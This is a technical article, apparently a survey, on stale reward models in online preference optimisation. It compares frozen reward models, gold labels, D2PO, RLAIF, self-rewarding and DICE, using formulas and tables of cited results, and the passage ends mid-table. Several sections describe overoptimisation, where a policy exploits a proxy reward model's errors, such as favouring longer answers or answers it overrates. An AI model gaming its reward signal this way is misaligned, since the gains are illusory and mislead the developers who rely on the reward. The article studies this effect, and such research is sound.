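# Stale Reward Models in Online Preference Optimisation: Labels from a Fixed Reward Model versus Gold Labels

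## Preference labels, reward models and the online training loop

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or a program picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the chosen one more probable and answers like the rejected one less probable. One reason to use comparisons is that they are often easier to collect than expert-written answers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

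Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. It has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers.

Training needs far more comparisons than most developers want to pay people to make. They therefore collect a limited number, train a second model to predict them, and use this reward model to label the rest. If they train the reward model once and freeze it, its training data covers only the kind of answers the policy produced at the start, while the policy keeps changing.

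### One prompt through the loop

Online preference optimisation trains a policy on comparisons between its own current outputs. For example, given a prompt that asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper, the policy writes two stories, which differ because sampling is random. A labeller picks the better one. The training code adjusts the policy's weights slightly in favour of that story, and the adjusted policy responds to the next prompt. Pairs sampled from the current policy are called on-policy pairs.

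Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran this loop on creative writing, with policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each of 192 prompts. A language model judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the code discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. The main runs lasted about 460 steps, so each required judgements on about 88,000 pairs, which explains the use of a model instead of human labellers.

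A gold label is a preference given by the source whose judgement defines the target, so it is correct by definition. A silver label is a preference given by a reward model trained to imitate that source. Gold labels are usually expensive. Silver labels require only computation, but their accuracy depends on how well the reward model imitates the source.

### From comparisons to a score

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs an assumption about how quality turns into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model:

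$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that the annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the quality of an answer, which nobody observes directly. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the annotator picks each answer half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of being picked, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can't determine an absolute level of quality.

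The reward model $r_\phi$ is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. Its weights $\phi$ come from minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of labelled comparisons, $y_w$ the winning and $y_l$ the losing answer of a pair, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the set. A pair with the winner scored 1 above the loser contributes a loss of 0.31. If the model scores the winner 1 below, the pair contributes 1.31.

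The loss is averaged only over $D$. If $D$ contains only answers from the initial policy, the loss does not directly constrain the scores of answers from a later policy, and any accuracy the reward model has on those answers comes from generalisation.

Once trained, a reward model labels a pair by scoring both answers and marking the one with the higher score as preferred. Some reward models don't produce scores, such as the judges that Raychev and colleagues used, which are generative reward models that read both stories and output A or B.

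### The DPO update

The classical method uses reinforcement learning to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that difference is penalised. One reason Rafailov and colleagues give for the penalty is that it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate.

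Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the reinforcement learning. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is hopeless to compute, since it adds up over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the $Z$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

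$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $h_\theta(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more probable the answer $y$ is under the policy than under the reference. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser, the bracket inside $\sigma$ is 0.14. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a 53% preference for the winner, so the loss still pushes the policy strongly to widen the gap. With a small $\beta$, the policy can move far from the reference before the loss becomes small.

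Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a larger weight when the policy's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, ranks $y_l$ above $y_w$. This weighting helps when the label is right, but it gives extra weight to a wrong label when the policy had ranked the pair correctly.

The pipeline in Rafailov and colleagues is offline. It samples pairs from the reference policy, labels them once and trains on the fixed set. Online DPO keeps the same loss but samples both answers from the model being trained. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the objective this way. Raychev and colleagues also make the labeller a variable. At step $t$ the policy $\pi_{\theta_t}$ produces $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a labeller $v$ sorts them into $y_v^+$ and $y_v^-$, which replace $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the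 loss. The ideal update uses the gold source as $v$. Using a reward model instead gives an approximation, whose quality depends on how closely the model's labels for the current pairs match the gold labels.

### Two senses of "online"

In this literature, "online" can refer to a method's answers or to its labels. A method is online in its answers if it trains on fresh pairs from the current policy. It is also online in its labels if the gold source keeps labelling those pairs during training.

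"Online" can describe either the labels or the answers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) use it for labels in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which they limit to interactive, online feedback. Raychev and colleagues use it for answers, and the judges in their online DPO never change after policy training begins. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call feedback offline when developers collect it ahead of training and never update it, and call answers off-policy when they come from a model other than the current policy. In their own method, a large language model (LLM) chooses between two fresh answers at every iteration.

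In a loop with a fixed reward model, only the answers are online. The policy generates new answers at every step, but the reward model that scores them was trained before the first step. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a method that keeps updating the reward model, describes such loops as online "with respect to the policy" but not with respect to preferences. A result showing that "online beats offline" may concern fresh answers, fresh labels or both, and readers have to check the set-up to find out which.

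The classification also depends on whom the policy is meant to satisfy. Guo and colleagues' method is online in both senses if the aim is to satisfy their LLM annotator, because the annotator's labels are then gold labels. If the aim is to satisfy people, the annotator is another fixed proxy, though it was not trained specifically on the initial policy's answers.

### What stands behind the word "gold"

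Most controlled experiments do not get their gold labels from people. Tracking the true reward through a training run takes a great many labels at many points, and paying people for all of them is rarely feasible.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the usual way round this. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained earlier on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. On the rest they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and could check the true reward at any point. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling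 for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this setup should carry over to human labels, because a small model imitating a large one simulates a large model imitating a human annotator, who is like a still larger model.

Other experiments use different sources of gold labels. Singhal and colleagues use programs that count nouns or measure edit distance to a correct calculation, as well as GPT-4 scores and a published reward model. In one setting of *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 serves as both policy and proxy reward model. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story as the winner.

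That last gold judge agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, so about one in five of its labels contradicts them. A gold model can also become less accurate as the policy changes, because it too was trained on only certain kinds of text. Raychev and colleagues point out that agreement on human-written stories does not show that a judge is reliable on stories from an optimised policy. Reward models may also share errors, which Gao and colleagues list among the reasons their synthetic setting might not transfer to the real world. If the proxy and gold models make the same error, their labels agree where a person would see a fault, and the experiment underestimates the harm from using a fixed reward model.

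Gold labels are the scarce resource, whatever their source. The gold budget is the total number of gold labels a method may use, including those collected before policy training starts. A method with a fixed reward model uses the whole budget at the start, on answers from the initial policy, while a method with a refreshed reward model keeps part of it to update the reward model during training, using answers the policy writes later. A comparison between the two is fair only if both have the same gold budget.

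### Staleness as a measurable quantity

Staleness is the loss of a reward model's agreement with gold labels on the current policy's answers, caused by the policy having moved since the model's training. To put a number on it, sample pairs from the current policy, have both the gold source and the reward model label them, and count matches. Singhal and colleagues measure agreement in this way and drop pairs that the gold source scores as ties. If $A_t$ is the agreement on pairs from the policy at step $t$, and $A_0$ the agreement on held-out pairs like those in the reward model's training data, then

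$$\text{staleness at step } t = A_0 - A_t$$

A reward model that matches gold labels on 80% of held-out pairs and 65% of current on-policy pairs has a staleness of 15 points. At 50% agreement, its labels are no better than chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, defines nearly the same quantity as staleness and calls it the reward-model generalization gap.

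Measuring $A_t$ requires gold labels on current answers, which a fixed reward model was meant to make unnecessary. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that overoptimisation is hard to detect during training without labelled data from the region the policy is exploring. A small sample of gold labels gives only a rough estimate. With 200 pairs, an agreement of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

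Raychev and colleagues present evidence that testing a reward model once on a fixed set of gold-labelled pairs is not a reliable guide for the whole run. They trained judges that output only a verdict and judges that first write out their reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed with gold more often on fixed pairs of human stories at every model size, but in seven of eight matched settings the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating under the gold evaluator. Among checkpoints of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy on fixed pairs trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

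Staleness would produce this pattern, but other causes might too. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family. A larger judge from outside the experiment compared the resulting stories on 80 prompts and chose the verdict-only side on only 42. The researchers also could not match proxy and gold verdicts for individual answers in their stored records, so $A_t$ is unknown for these runs.

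The measure counts all pairs equally, even though some disagreements move the policy much more than others under the DPO loss. It can also fall because the pairs have become harder to rank. In one of the policies that Raychev and colleagues trained, 94% of the stories at the peak rating opened with the same line, and near-identical answers are difficult for any reward model to rank. A cleaner test would compare the old reward model with a new one trained on current pairs, roughly as Ackermann and colleagues do in their theory.

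### Old rollouts, changing preferences and overoptimisation

Much recent work uses "staleness" to mean a lag in the policy that generates answers, not in the reward model. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some machines generate answers (rollouts) while others update the policy, so the updates run on answers from a slightly older policy. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, study this lag in an algorithm that samples a group of answers per prompt and favours those scoring above the group's average. Their generating policy receives new weights every $S$ updates, so its age climbs from 0 to $S-1$ updates and drops back to 0. The largest learning rate that kept training stable was roughly proportional to $1/S$. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) splits the lag into the part that builds up during generation and the part that builds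 up while a finished answer waits to be used in an update.

In the experiments of Song and colleagues, the reward is a check of whether the answer is correct, which does not become outdated. The staleness comes from answers that are too old for the current policy. With a stale reward model, the answers are fresh but the model that labels them is out of date. Copying new weights to the machines that generate answers requires no labels, whereas updating a reward model usually does.

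Preferences can also change while the answers stay the same. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) call this preference drift in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. They let the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on time, $r(x,y,t)$, and multiply each comparison's term in the DPO loss by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $t$ is the time of the label, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label from twenty steps ago counts 38% as much as the newest. Discounting labels by age makes sense if the old ones have become false, but under reward-model staleness they are still true of the answers they describe, which the policy no longer writes.

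Overoptimisation is the outcome in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Staleness can cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on data in which longer answers were better, which goes on rewarding length past the point where it helps. They expect failures of this type, outside the training distribution, to account for most of the eventual fall in gold reward in their experiments, but they did not isolate this effect.

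Noise is another cause, even when the kind of answers stays the same. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward plus an independent random error of the same variance, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects for positive errors as much as for quality, and on average only half of the apparent gain is a gain in gold reward. A new reward model with equally noisy scores would have the same shortfall. A reward model may also have learned a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, and the gold labels may not match what people want. Gao and colleagues do not test this last mismatch, because their experiment treats the gold model as the truth by definition.

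A reward model can also be stale without any overoptimisation. If its agreement with gold labels falls from 80% to 65%, it still ranks about two in three pairs correctly, and a policy trained on its labels may keep improving, though more slowly than with gold labels.

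## The methods, by where the labels come from

Online preference optimisation methods all sample responses, label them and update the policy. They differ mainly in where the labels come from, which can be a frozen reward model, the gold source, a reward model that keeps receiving gold labels, or the policy itself.

Singhal and colleagues define the variants of the loop so that each differs from the next by one change. OPO (static RM) uses a frozen reward model as the labeller, while OPO (gold) has the gold source label every pair. Ordinary DPO also uses gold labels, but its answers come only from the initial policy. In the code that Singhal, Lambert and colleagues published, a single argument of the training script sets the labeller. It can be the name of a stored reward model, the name of a gold function, or the address of a server where a reward model keeps learning while the policy trains.

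### A frozen reward model

OPO (static RM) spends the whole gold budget before policy training starts:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the initial policy and get a gold label for each.
2. Train a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then freeze it.
3. Draw a prompt and sample two answers from the current policy.
4. Score both answers with the reward model and mark the higher-scoring one as the winner.
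5. Make one DPO update on the pair and return to step 3.

In Singhal and colleagues' main experiments, steps 1 and 2 used between 2,600 and 5,600 gold labels, depending on the task, and the reward model then labelled 64,000 pairs. The later steps require only computation, so a developer can run them for as long as the labels remain useful.

Labelling with a reward model and training with a pairwise loss is older than the name OPO. Sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback (SLiC-HF), from 2023, is one precursor. Guo and colleagues give its loss in a form that is easy to compare with DPO:

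$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}}(\theta) = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \beta\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

$h_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probability of $y$. The DPO loss shrinks as the gap in $h_\theta$ between winner and loser grows, but it never reaches zero. The SLiC loss is exactly zero once the gap exceeds $1/\beta$, and the pair then has no effect on the policy. The SLiC loss works with any labeller. Singhal and colleagues list SLiC-HF among the methods that label with a learned reward model, while Guo and colleagues also test an offline version that needs no reward model.

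Another precursor from 2023, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), uses the reward model to choose the answers as well as to label them. It draws answers from the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, using rejection sampling to avoid computing $Z(x)$. It samples an answer from the reference policy and keeps it with probability $e^{(r(x,y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that scores 1 below the maximum has a 14% chance of being kept. RSO then builds pairs from the kept answers and trains on them with either the DPO or the SLiC loss, according to *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024), a paper on a related method. Errors in the reward model therefore affect both which answers appear in the training data and which answer in each pair is labelled as preferred.

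Singhal and colleagues describe their OPO implementation as similar to RSO. Guo and colleagues object that in all these methods the reward model learns from one distribution of answers and then labels another. They distinguish two mismatches. The first is present from the first training step, because the preference data may come from a different model than the initial policy. Staleness refers only to the second, which arises as the policy moves further from that data during training.

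Both can occur in the recipe that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published as *RLHF Workflow*. They call it online iterative RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but their reward model stays fixed across rounds. The practical version of their algorithm takes the reward model as an input, and nothing inside the loop changes it. Each of the three rounds runs as follows:

1. Train the policy with DPO on all the pairs collected so far, always with the original fine-tuned model as the reference.
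2. Take 20,000 new prompts and sample several answers to each, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, so that they vary more.
3. Score all the answers with the reward model, and make a pair from the best and the worst answer to each prompt.
4. Add the new pairs to the data set.

The number of answers per prompt is eight in the description of the method but sixteen in the description of the data. In the first round there are no pairs yet, so the answers come from the original fine-tuned model. The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that the researchers trained for one epoch on a mixture of public preference data sets. Most of its training answers therefore came from other models or from people, rather than from the policy whose answers it would label.

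The convergence guarantee in the same paper assumes a better labeller, a preference oracle that stands in for a human rater and labels every new pair. Human feedback was too expensive, so Dong and colleagues used the reward model instead. With this change, the guarantee can only cover progress towards the reward model's preferences. They justify the substitution by conjecturing that a reward model usually generalises better than a policy, because telling good answers from bad ones is easier than writing good ones. Singhal and colleagues start from the same hypothesis.

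Three rounds improved the policy. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-controlled win rate was 10.2% for the fine-tuned model, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after the iterative runs. But the gain depended heavily on the reward model. When Dong and colleagues replaced theirs with UltraRM-13B, a public reward model whose scores favour long answers more strongly, the win rate was 20.7%, lower than with offline DPO. On another benchmark, which has no length correction, the UltraRM policy scored slightly higher than offline DPO, 24.3 to 22.4. A frozen reward model applies the same bias in every round, and UltraRM's bias led the policy to write longer answers. The experiment did not track either reward model's agreement with gold labels as the policy changed, so it cannot separate the effects of staleness from those of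 the reward models' initial flaws.

### Gold labels for every pair

OPO (gold) uses the gold source instead of a reward model to label the winner of every pair. This rules out staleness but requires a gold label for each new pair.

Scarce labels create a different problem. On the Word Collector task, where a policy must fit as many of 30 common words as possible into a short answer, Singhal and colleagues gave OPO (gold) 4,000 labels during training. One DPO update per pair would have given far fewer updates than the 64,000 in the reward-model runs, so they trained on each batch four times, the equivalent of 16,000 pairs. Sixteen passes would have matched the 64,000, but training collapsed, and repeating the correct labels did not make up for having fewer distinct pairs.

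If a language model is an acceptable gold source, the supply is less of a problem. In online AI feedback, the method of Guo and colleagues, each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two answers from the current policy.
2. Ask a large language model which answer is better, once in each order, and average the results to cancel any preference for a position.
3. Mark the answer with the higher average as the winner.
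4. Update the policy with any pairwise loss. Guo and colleagues tried DPO, SLiC and a squared-error relative called IPO.

The method treats the sampled answers and their labels as constants when it computes the gradient of the loss, even though the policy's weights affect which answers it samples and therefore which labels they receive.

In the experiments, PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, labelled answers from PaLM 2-XS, a much smaller model in the same family. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO in 64% of comparisons and offline DPO in 8%, and the rest were ties. The gain cannot all be attributed to fresh labels, because offline DPO learned from human labels on other models' answers. The two methods therefore differed in the source of the labels, their timing and the answers being labelled.

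Labelling is expensive even when a model does it. Online DPO overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or 512,000 labelled pairs, and the annotator processed each pair twice. But developers can change the target by editing a prompt. When Guo and colleagues prompted the annotator to prefer short answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the summaries were still better than those of the fine-tuned model. With a trained reward model, the same change would have required new labels and retraining.

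*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a successor, replaces the pairwise verdicts with scores. It argues that binary preferences limit what an LLM annotator can contribute, and that losses designed for offline data are poorly suited to online training. The annotator scores several answers to each prompt, and training raises the likelihood of each answer according to a weight computed from its score. The same update can also use scores from an existing reward model, in which case the labels would again come from a frozen model.

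### Direct-RLAIF: scoring without a trained reward model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) call a reward model "stale" when it falls behind the policy. In the usual version of RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model labels a set of pairs, a reward model learns from these labels, and the policy trains against the reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this distilled RLAIF because the reward model is a compressed copy of the labeller.

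One remedy for staleness is to train a new reward model on the latest policy from time to time, which Lee and colleagues consider slow. They propose direct-RLAIF instead, in which the language model scores each answer during training:

1. Prompt the language model to rate the answer from 1 to 10.
2. Read off the probability it assigns to each of the ten numbers and normalise these to sum to one.
3. Compute the weighted average $s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$.
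4. Rescale the average to lie between −1 and 1, and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

If the language model gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 8 and 0.4 to a rating of 7, the score is 7.6, and linear rescaling makes the reward about 0.47. The average distinguishes between answers whose most likely rating is 8. Direct-RLAIF doesn't use pairs, so it is not a form of OPO, but its labeller, like an OPO labeller, has to judge whatever the current policy writes.

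To see how much using a trained reward model hurt performance, Lee and colleagues compared direct-RLAIF with distilled RLAIF on summarisation, using PaLM 2-XS as the labeller in both cases. Human evaluators preferred direct-RLAIF to the fine-tuned model 74% of the time and distilled RLAIF to the fine-tuned model 68% of the time. When they compared the two RLAIF methods side by side, they chose direct-RLAIF 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct-RLAIF did better because the policy no longer depends on an imperfect copy of the labeller and because the labeller does not go stale. The experiment does not separate these two effects. The labeller's task also differed, from choosing between two answers in distilled RLAIF to rating one in direct-RLAIF.

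Direct-RLAIF needs a labeller small enough to run on every answer. Distilled RLAIF uses the labeller only once, before reinforcement learning starts, so developers can use a larger one. PaLM 2-L agreed with human preferences on 78% of summary pairs, while PaLM 2-XS, which the direct-RLAIF runs used to save computation, agreed on 63%. A developer with limited compute may thus have to choose between distilling a more accurate labeller into a fixed reward model that goes stale and using a less accurate labeller to score new answers throughout training.

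### D2PO: gold labels that refresh the reward model

D2PO, short for discriminator-guided DPO, keeps the cheap silver labels but uses a stream of gold labels to update the model that produces them. The discriminator is a reward model $R$ by default. Singhal and colleagues start by training it on 1,600 gold-labelled pairs, and they give the policy an initial round of DPO on the same pairs. Let $N$ be the number of pairs the policy will write, $P$ the number of gold labels available during training, and $T_P$ the number of times the method collects them. The algorithm is then:

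1. Draw a prompt $x$ and sample two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from the current policy.
2. Store the pair in a pool of candidates.
3. Score both answers with $R$. The higher score decides the silver label.
4. Update the policy on the silver-labelled pair with DPO. The reward model does not change.
5. After every $N/T_P$ pairs, pick the $P/T_P$ candidates with the smallest gap $|R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)|$ and send them to the gold source.
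6. Update $R$ on these gold labels with the Bradley-Terry loss.
7. Update the policy on the same gold labels with DPO.
8. Empty the pool and return to step 1.

Gold labels update both the policy and the reward model $R$, while silver labels update only the policy. If $R$ also trained on its own labels, it would learn nothing new about the gold source and would reinforce its existing errors. A pair chosen in step 5 has already updated the policy once with its silver label. If that label was wrong, the gold update in step 7 pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

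The selection rule in step 5 is standard in active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling. When two scores differ by 0.1, the Bradley-Terry probability for the higher one is only 52%, so the silver label is close to a coin toss and a gold label can add a lot of information. However, the rule can miss errors that matter for staleness. If the policy has found answers that $R$ overrates by a wide margin, pairs containing them will have a large score gap and will rarely be sent for gold labels. Choosing pairs at random would catch some of them. Singhal and colleagues report that the two rules generally performed similarly, but that random choice worked better on Contrastive Distillation, a task where the reward is the difference between the log-probabilities that a larger and a smaller language model assign to the text.

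On Word Collector, the method collects 2 gold labels for every 32 silver ones. A budget of 4,000 gold labels lasts for $4{,}000 / 2 = 2{,}000$ collections, and in that time the reward model labels $2{,}000 \times 32 = 64{,}000$ pairs. The 1,600 initial labels bring the gold total to 5,600. The same calculation for other tasks gives:

| Task | Silver labels per collection | Gold labels per collection | Collections | Gold labels during training | Silver labels in total |
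|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | 32 | 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Unique Nouns | 64 | 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | 160 | 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 64,000 |
| Math Expressions | 160 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| UltraFeedback chat prompts, GPT-4 as gold source | 1,280 | 100 | 5 | 500 | 6,400 |

On Word Collector, OPO (static RM) used the same budget as D2PO, 5,600 gold and 64,000 silver labels. The main difference there is when the gold labels were collected and whose answers they covered. On Unique Nouns and Math Expressions, OPO (static RM) had more silver labels than D2PO.

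On Word Collector, 4,000 of the 68,000 labels used to update the D2PO policy after initialisation were gold, or about 6%, so most of what the policy learned from the gold source came through the reward model. On the UltraFeedback prompts, 500 GPT-4 labels cost 60 dollars. At the same 12 cents each, gold labels for all 6,400 silver-labelled pairs would have cost 768 dollars. In most of Singhal and colleagues' experiments, D2PO needed fewer gold labels than OPO (gold) to reach a given gold reward.

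A program can supply two labels at each of 2,000 points in a training run without delaying it. People could do so only if they were on call throughout the run. The five batches of 100 in the UltraFeedback setting are closer to what an annotation team could manage. D2PO also has to train a second model, the reward model, which runs as a separate server that the policy's training code queries. In Singhal and colleagues' example configuration, the server trains four times on each new batch of gold labels.

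More recent systems, including Google DeepMind's online RLHF and a method called SEA, also update a reward model with new labels during training. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old comparisons, which requires no new gold labels.

### The policy as its own labeller

If the policy labels its own answers, the labeller changes whenever the policy does. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built on Iterative DPO, an earlier method in which a fixed external reward model chose the preferred answers. They wanted to remove the limit that a frozen reward model sets on the policy it trains.

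Their starting point was Llama 2 70B, and they first fine-tuned it on two kinds of data. One was 3,200 human-written answers to instructions. The other was 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A language model wrote these judgements, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers as people had ranked them. The resulting model, $M_1$, could both answer and judge. Each round then has the following steps:

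1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model $M_t$ writes four answers to each prompt.
3. $M_t$ scores each answer from 0 to 5 against a list of criteria such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the code averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO on these pairs turns $M_t$ into $M_{t+1}$.

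The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. With GPT-4 as the judge, $M_2$ won 55.5% of comparisons against $M_1$ and lost 11.7%, and $M_3$ won 47.7% against $M_2$ and lost 12.5%. The policy did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues report that the model also became a better judge from round to round, although they added no new human judgements. They tested it each round on the same human-ranked answers from a public data set. Higher scores on this test show that the model got better at judging human-written text. They do not establish that $M_2$ judged its own answers as well as $M_1$ had judged its own, which is the comparison that would reveal staleness.

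A model can also label its answers without writing any judgement, because the implicit reward from DPO, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, already scores them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use it in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, whose method is called DICE. It starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that has been through DPO with reference $\pi_{-1}$. In round $t$:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from $\pi_{t-1}$.
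2. Score each answer with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in characters.
3. Make a pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and choose $\alpha$ so that winners and losers have about the same average length.
4. Mix in a share of the original preference pairs.
5. Train with DPO, using $\pi_{t-1}$ as both the starting point and the new reference.

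Without the length term, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers in the first round. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.023 brought the average difference to −21 characters. DICE includes the original pairs in training because the implicit reward is an imperfect proxy, and training on it alone could erase what the policy had learned from the first preference data. On AlpacaEval 2, DICE raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.0 percentage points for one starting model and 9.4 for another. Chen and colleagues also found DICE competitive with separate reward models trained on the same data.

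The implicit reward is recomputed in every round, but that alone adds little knowledge of the gold source. Suppose the first round scores answers with a reward $r_1$, and DPO reaches the exact optimum for it. Then $\pi_1$ is $\pi_0$ reweighted by $e^{r_1/\beta}$, and the labeller for the second round is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = r_1(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so the new labeller ranks them exactly as the old one did. In this ideal case, DICE is OPO with a frozen reward model. Real training departs from the ideal, partly because of the replayed pairs, but those pairs only have old gold labels on old answers. When Singhal and colleagues used the policy's own implicit reward as the discriminator in D2PO, while still collecting fresh gold labels, it did worse than a separate discriminator on most tasks. They suspect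 the cause was errors in the silver labels, which also update the labeller in this variant.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later extended self-labelling to mathematics, where the original method had not helped, by having the model judge individual steps of a solution. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) is about making a model's different internal reward signals agree. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which the reward is the log-probability of the answer under the current policy. With $\beta = 1$ and the current policy as the reference, the optimal policy is the current one with every probability squared and then renormalised, so two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%. This shifts probability towards answers that were already more likely, which is an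 improvement only if those answers were good.

### What each method updates, and at what cost

The methods differ in how much new gold information reaches the policy after training starts, and in what each further label costs.

| Method | What it updates during training | Labels for the policy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPO (static RM) | Policy | Silver, from a frozen reward model | All gold labels up front; 5,600 on Word Collector |
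| Iterative DPO in Dong and colleagues | Policy, in three rounds | Silver, from a frozen reward model | No new gold labels; 8 or 16 answers to write and score for each of 60,000 prompts |
| OPO (gold) | Policy | Gold | One gold label per new pair; 5,600 in total on Word Collector |
| Online AI feedback | Policy | An LLM's choice between two answers | Two LLM queries per pair |
| Direct-RLAIF | Policy, by reinforcement learning | An LLM's score for each answer | One LLM query per answer |
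| D2PO | Policy and reward model | Mostly silver, some gold; the reward model gets gold only | 5,600 gold labels on Word Collector, 4,000 of them during training, and a second model to train |
| Self-rewarding | Policy, which is also the judge | The policy's own written scores | No new gold labels; 12 judgements per prompt |
| DICE | Policy, and with it the implicit reward | Implicit reward, plus replayed original pairs | No new gold labels; each answer's probability under two models |

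## Theory: why a fixed reward model fails as the policy moves, and what refreshing can break

Suppose that answers differ only in their length $y$, and that the gold reward is $10y - y^2$. Quality rises up to a length of 5 and falls after that:

| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
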